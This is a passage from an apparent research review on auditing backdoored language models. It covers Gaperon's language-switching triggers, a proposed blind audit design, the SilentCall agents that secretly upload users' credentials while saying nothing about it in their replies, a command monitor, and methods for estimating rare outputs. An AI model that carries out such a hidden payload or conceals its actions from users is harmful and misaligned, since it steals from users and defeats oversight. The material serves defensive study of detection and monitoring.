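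They then tested whether a feature was necessary by removing it on triggered prompts and counting how often the model still switched language. They tested whether it was sufficient by adding it to ordinary English prompts.

In layer 15 of the larger model, one autoencoder trained on attention outputs had a feature with a perfect F1 score. Adding features from that autoencoder to ordinary prompts produced French at most 1% of the time, and removing them from triggered prompts had no effect. An autoencoder trained on the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, had a feature with an F1 score of 0.999. Adding one of its features produced French on 89% of ordinary prompts, and removing the selected features cut the rate on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

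A defender who only wanted to detect the trigger could use either autoencoder. But if the defender chose the attention feature for its perfect score and tried to repair the model by removing it, the model's behavior would not have changed.

Features can also appear too late in the model to be useful. In the last layer, the features that best matched the French trigger mostly promoted common French words. Removing them did not reduce how often the model wrote French (77% of triggered prompts, compared with 71% before), because earlier layers had already determined the language.

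It was easier to stop the model from writing German than to make it start. In one case, removing features lowered the German rate on triggered prompts from 92% to zero, but in the layer-by-layer tests, adding trigger features produced German on at most 1% of ordinary prompts. Antoun and colleagues point out that German makes up less than 1% of the training text, so the model may be too weak in German for one feature to be enough. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a single feature from another autoencoder, trained on text without the triggers, pushed 93% of ordinary prompts into German. The features that responded to the trigger were the wrong ones for steering the model into German.

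### What a blind test would require

In all three Gaperon studies, the researchers knew the trigger and the payload from the start, and some of them had helped to build the models. Lasnier and colleagues' procedure compares a real trigger with fake ones, so it requires the real one. Antoun and colleagues used triggered prompts to choose features and earlier circuit studies to choose the token position. An auditor with this information would already know which input activates the backdoor. These studies explain a known backdoor, which is much easier than finding or predicting an unknown one.

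Antoun and colleagues came closest to a blind audit when they trained autoencoders on text with the triggers removed. In layer 15, the best features still had F1 scores of 0.82 for the French trigger and 0.91 for the German one. But the researchers needed triggered prompts to pick those features out of tens of thousands. Without such prompts, an auditor could still search for features that make the model write French. A clean bilingual model would have these too, so finding one would not be evidence of a backdoor.

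A real blind test would need two teams. The first would prepare perhaps 20 models, some with backdoors and others trained only to recognise a rare but harmless phrase. The second team, the auditors, would receive the weights and a clean reference model, but would not be told the triggers, the payloads or how many models had backdoors. Before anyone ran a triggered prompt, the auditors would write down whether each model has a backdoor, which new inputs will activate it and what the model will then do. The first team would then test those predictions on inputs that the auditors had not seen.

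The three predictions need separate scores, since an auditor could do well at detecting whether a backdoor exists and badly on the rest. If half of the 20 models have backdoors, an auditor who tosses a coin for each would classify 15 or more correctly only about 2% of the time. Comparing the results with those of a third team that has the same time but only black-box access would show how much of the success came from reading the internals. People who know how the auditors work should build some of the backdoors, to test whether the methods still work against an adaptive attacker.

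Two existing studies use parts of this design. Khilar finalized the scanning procedure before creating new triggers, but made both the scan and the models and gave every backdoor the same payload. The sandbagging game described earlier separated the two teams and included innocent models, but its auditors were looking for models that hid their abilities, not for triggers.

### When the action depends on the context

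Complete knowledge of the Gaperon circuit would let an auditor predict only the language of the output. The trigger makes the model write French, but the words depend on the passage before it. Similarly, in the 2024 sleeper agent, the same date can lead to different flaws in different programs and to none in an answer about history. To predict what a model will do, an auditor has to know how the trigger combines with the request and, for an agent, which tools and files are available.

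*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) is an intermediate case, because its payload is fixed but appears among many different legitimate actions. The team fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as software agents. When the system date is in 2026, the agents do what the user asked but also issue a command that uploads the user's credentials to an outside server. They issued the upload command on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and in 95% to 97% of these cases it appeared alongside the legitimate command.

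When the models always chose the most likely next token, none of the agents' replies mentioned the upload. The original 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, shown the same command and its result, mentioned it in over 90% of their replies. The researchers had inserted the upload into existing conversations without changing the replies, and the agents learned to imitate those replies without any reward for silence. An auditor who reads only what an agent tells its user would therefore predict the wrong action.

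A defender can sometimes discover what this backdoor does before finding its trigger. When the researchers sampled from the 4-billion-parameter model at a temperature of 1.2, which makes its choices more random, it attempted the upload on about 1.3% of requests without the trigger. At that rate, 300 requests would give a defender about a 98% chance of seeing an attempt at least once. The defender would then know what the hidden behaviour is, but not that the date controls it. An attacker can make these attempts rarer. One version of the model with further training attempted the upload about half as often.

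Checking each of an agent's actions may be easier than predicting them from the model's internals. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that needs no access to the agent's weights or activations. A small classifier screens every command and passes the most dangerous-looking ones to a language model, which reads the conversation to check whether the user's request justifies them. On 10,007 commands, the monitor caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands.

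However, every malicious command in that test was the same upload. Pallakonda and colleagues say that performance against varied payloads is a separate question. A backdoor that chose a different, plausible-looking command each time would be a much harder test. False alarms also add up, as they do for activation-based detectors. If they are independent, 50 legitimate commands have about a 58% chance of causing at least one.

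### Estimating the risk without finding a trigger

A defender might settle for predicting how often a model will do something dangerous, without learning which inputs cause it. A hash function shows that this can be possible in principle. SHA-256 turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but the chance that a random input will produce it is easy to estimate. It is about one in $2^{256}$.

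Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tried something similar with small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They chose output tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and determined the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples. They gave each estimation method the equivalent of only 65,536 runs of the model.

One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the rare token more likely, then reweights the results to match the original input distribution. Suppose the token appears for 2% of the inputs drawn this way, and each of those inputs is a million times less likely under the original distribution than under the search. The estimate is then $0.02\times10^{-6}$, or 2 in 100 million. Both versions use gradients, so a defender with only black-box access could not run them in this form.

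The other approach, the activation method mentioned earlier, splits each recorded activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the samples, then combines the first part of one activation with the second part of another. From 65,536 activations, it can form about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the rare token.

Importance sampling was more accurate in these experiments. Before comparing the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a defender would not know.

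Parulekar and Liu's alternative breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, nine successive steps, each with a one in ten chance, give a probability of one in a billion. The method also searches among activations rather than inputs. It usually did better when overestimates and underestimates were treated as equally bad. When underestimates were treated as much worse, as they would be for someone deciding whether a model is safe to release, Wu and Hilton's activation method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

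None of this yet predicts the risk from an exact trigger. If inputs are random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the probability that a specific five-token string appears at a given position is about $3\times10^{-24}$. The smallest probability in these experiments was about 300 trillion times larger. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution broad enough to include any input the model might receive in use, then estimating the chance of a catastrophe. To avoid false alarms, the definition of a catastrophe would have to exclude anything a harmless model might do by accident.

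ARC's newer method for randomly initialised networks uses no samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate a network's average output from its weights. For example, suppose a single unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and its input follows a standard normal distribution. Its average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399, whereas an average over 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006. For a whole network, the method carries averages, correlations and more complicated statistics from each layer to the next.

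On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was in some cases over 100 times more efficient than sampling, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer. Wu and colleagues hope developers will eventually be able to train models against such estimates to make catastrophic behaviour less likely.

These networks were untrained, so they contained no hidden rule. The proof also covers only the average error over randomly chosen weights. A backdoored network's weights are not chosen at random, so it could be an exception where the estimate is badly wrong.

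### Conditions for a successful prediction

Predicting whether a model has a backdoor depends on having clean models that resemble it in every other way. Khilar's scan can also flag a model without naming a trigger, by checking whether its highest score exceeds that of every clean model. This flagged every backdoored model, but also two of six clean models, which had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms. A defender who doesn't know how the suspect model was trained might overlook another such difference in training.

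Predictions of what will activate a hidden behavior have worked best for variations on a known trigger. In Kulumba and colleagues' circuit, the model seems to assemble each Latin word from its tokens and then add the three results together. The order of addition doesn't matter, so if this account is right, the words should work in any order, but scrambling tokens across words should break the trigger. In five of the six possible word orders, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time. Scrambling the tokens left a preference for French on only 12% of prompts.

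The account was less successful with the words in reverse order, which worked only 70% of the time. The researchers suggest that some heads depend on the position of each word, but they proposed this after seeing the result. In the decision-tree defence, by contrast, a proof connects the trigger to a deep leaf, so the defender can judge inputs that nobody has tried. Researchers would have to predict success rates for new variations, such as the three words scattered through a sentence, before testing them to give similar confidence in the Gaperon circuit.

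A triggered model's behavior is easiest to predict when the payload uses an ability that the model already has and that researchers can measure, as French did. The same circuit analysis of the German trigger produced results too noisy to interpret, which Kulumba and colleagues attribute to the model's limited German. Insecure code is also harder to predict, because no short list of tokens separates unsafe programs from safe ones in the way that a list of French words separates French from English.

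Knowing how a model was trained does not always make its behaviour predictable either. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 agents with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. Near the minimum amount of poisoned data needed to install the backdoor, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The ratio of poisoned to clean examples better predicted whether the trigger controlled the payload. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 agents with a working backdoor attempted the upload on at most 2% of untriggered requests. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.
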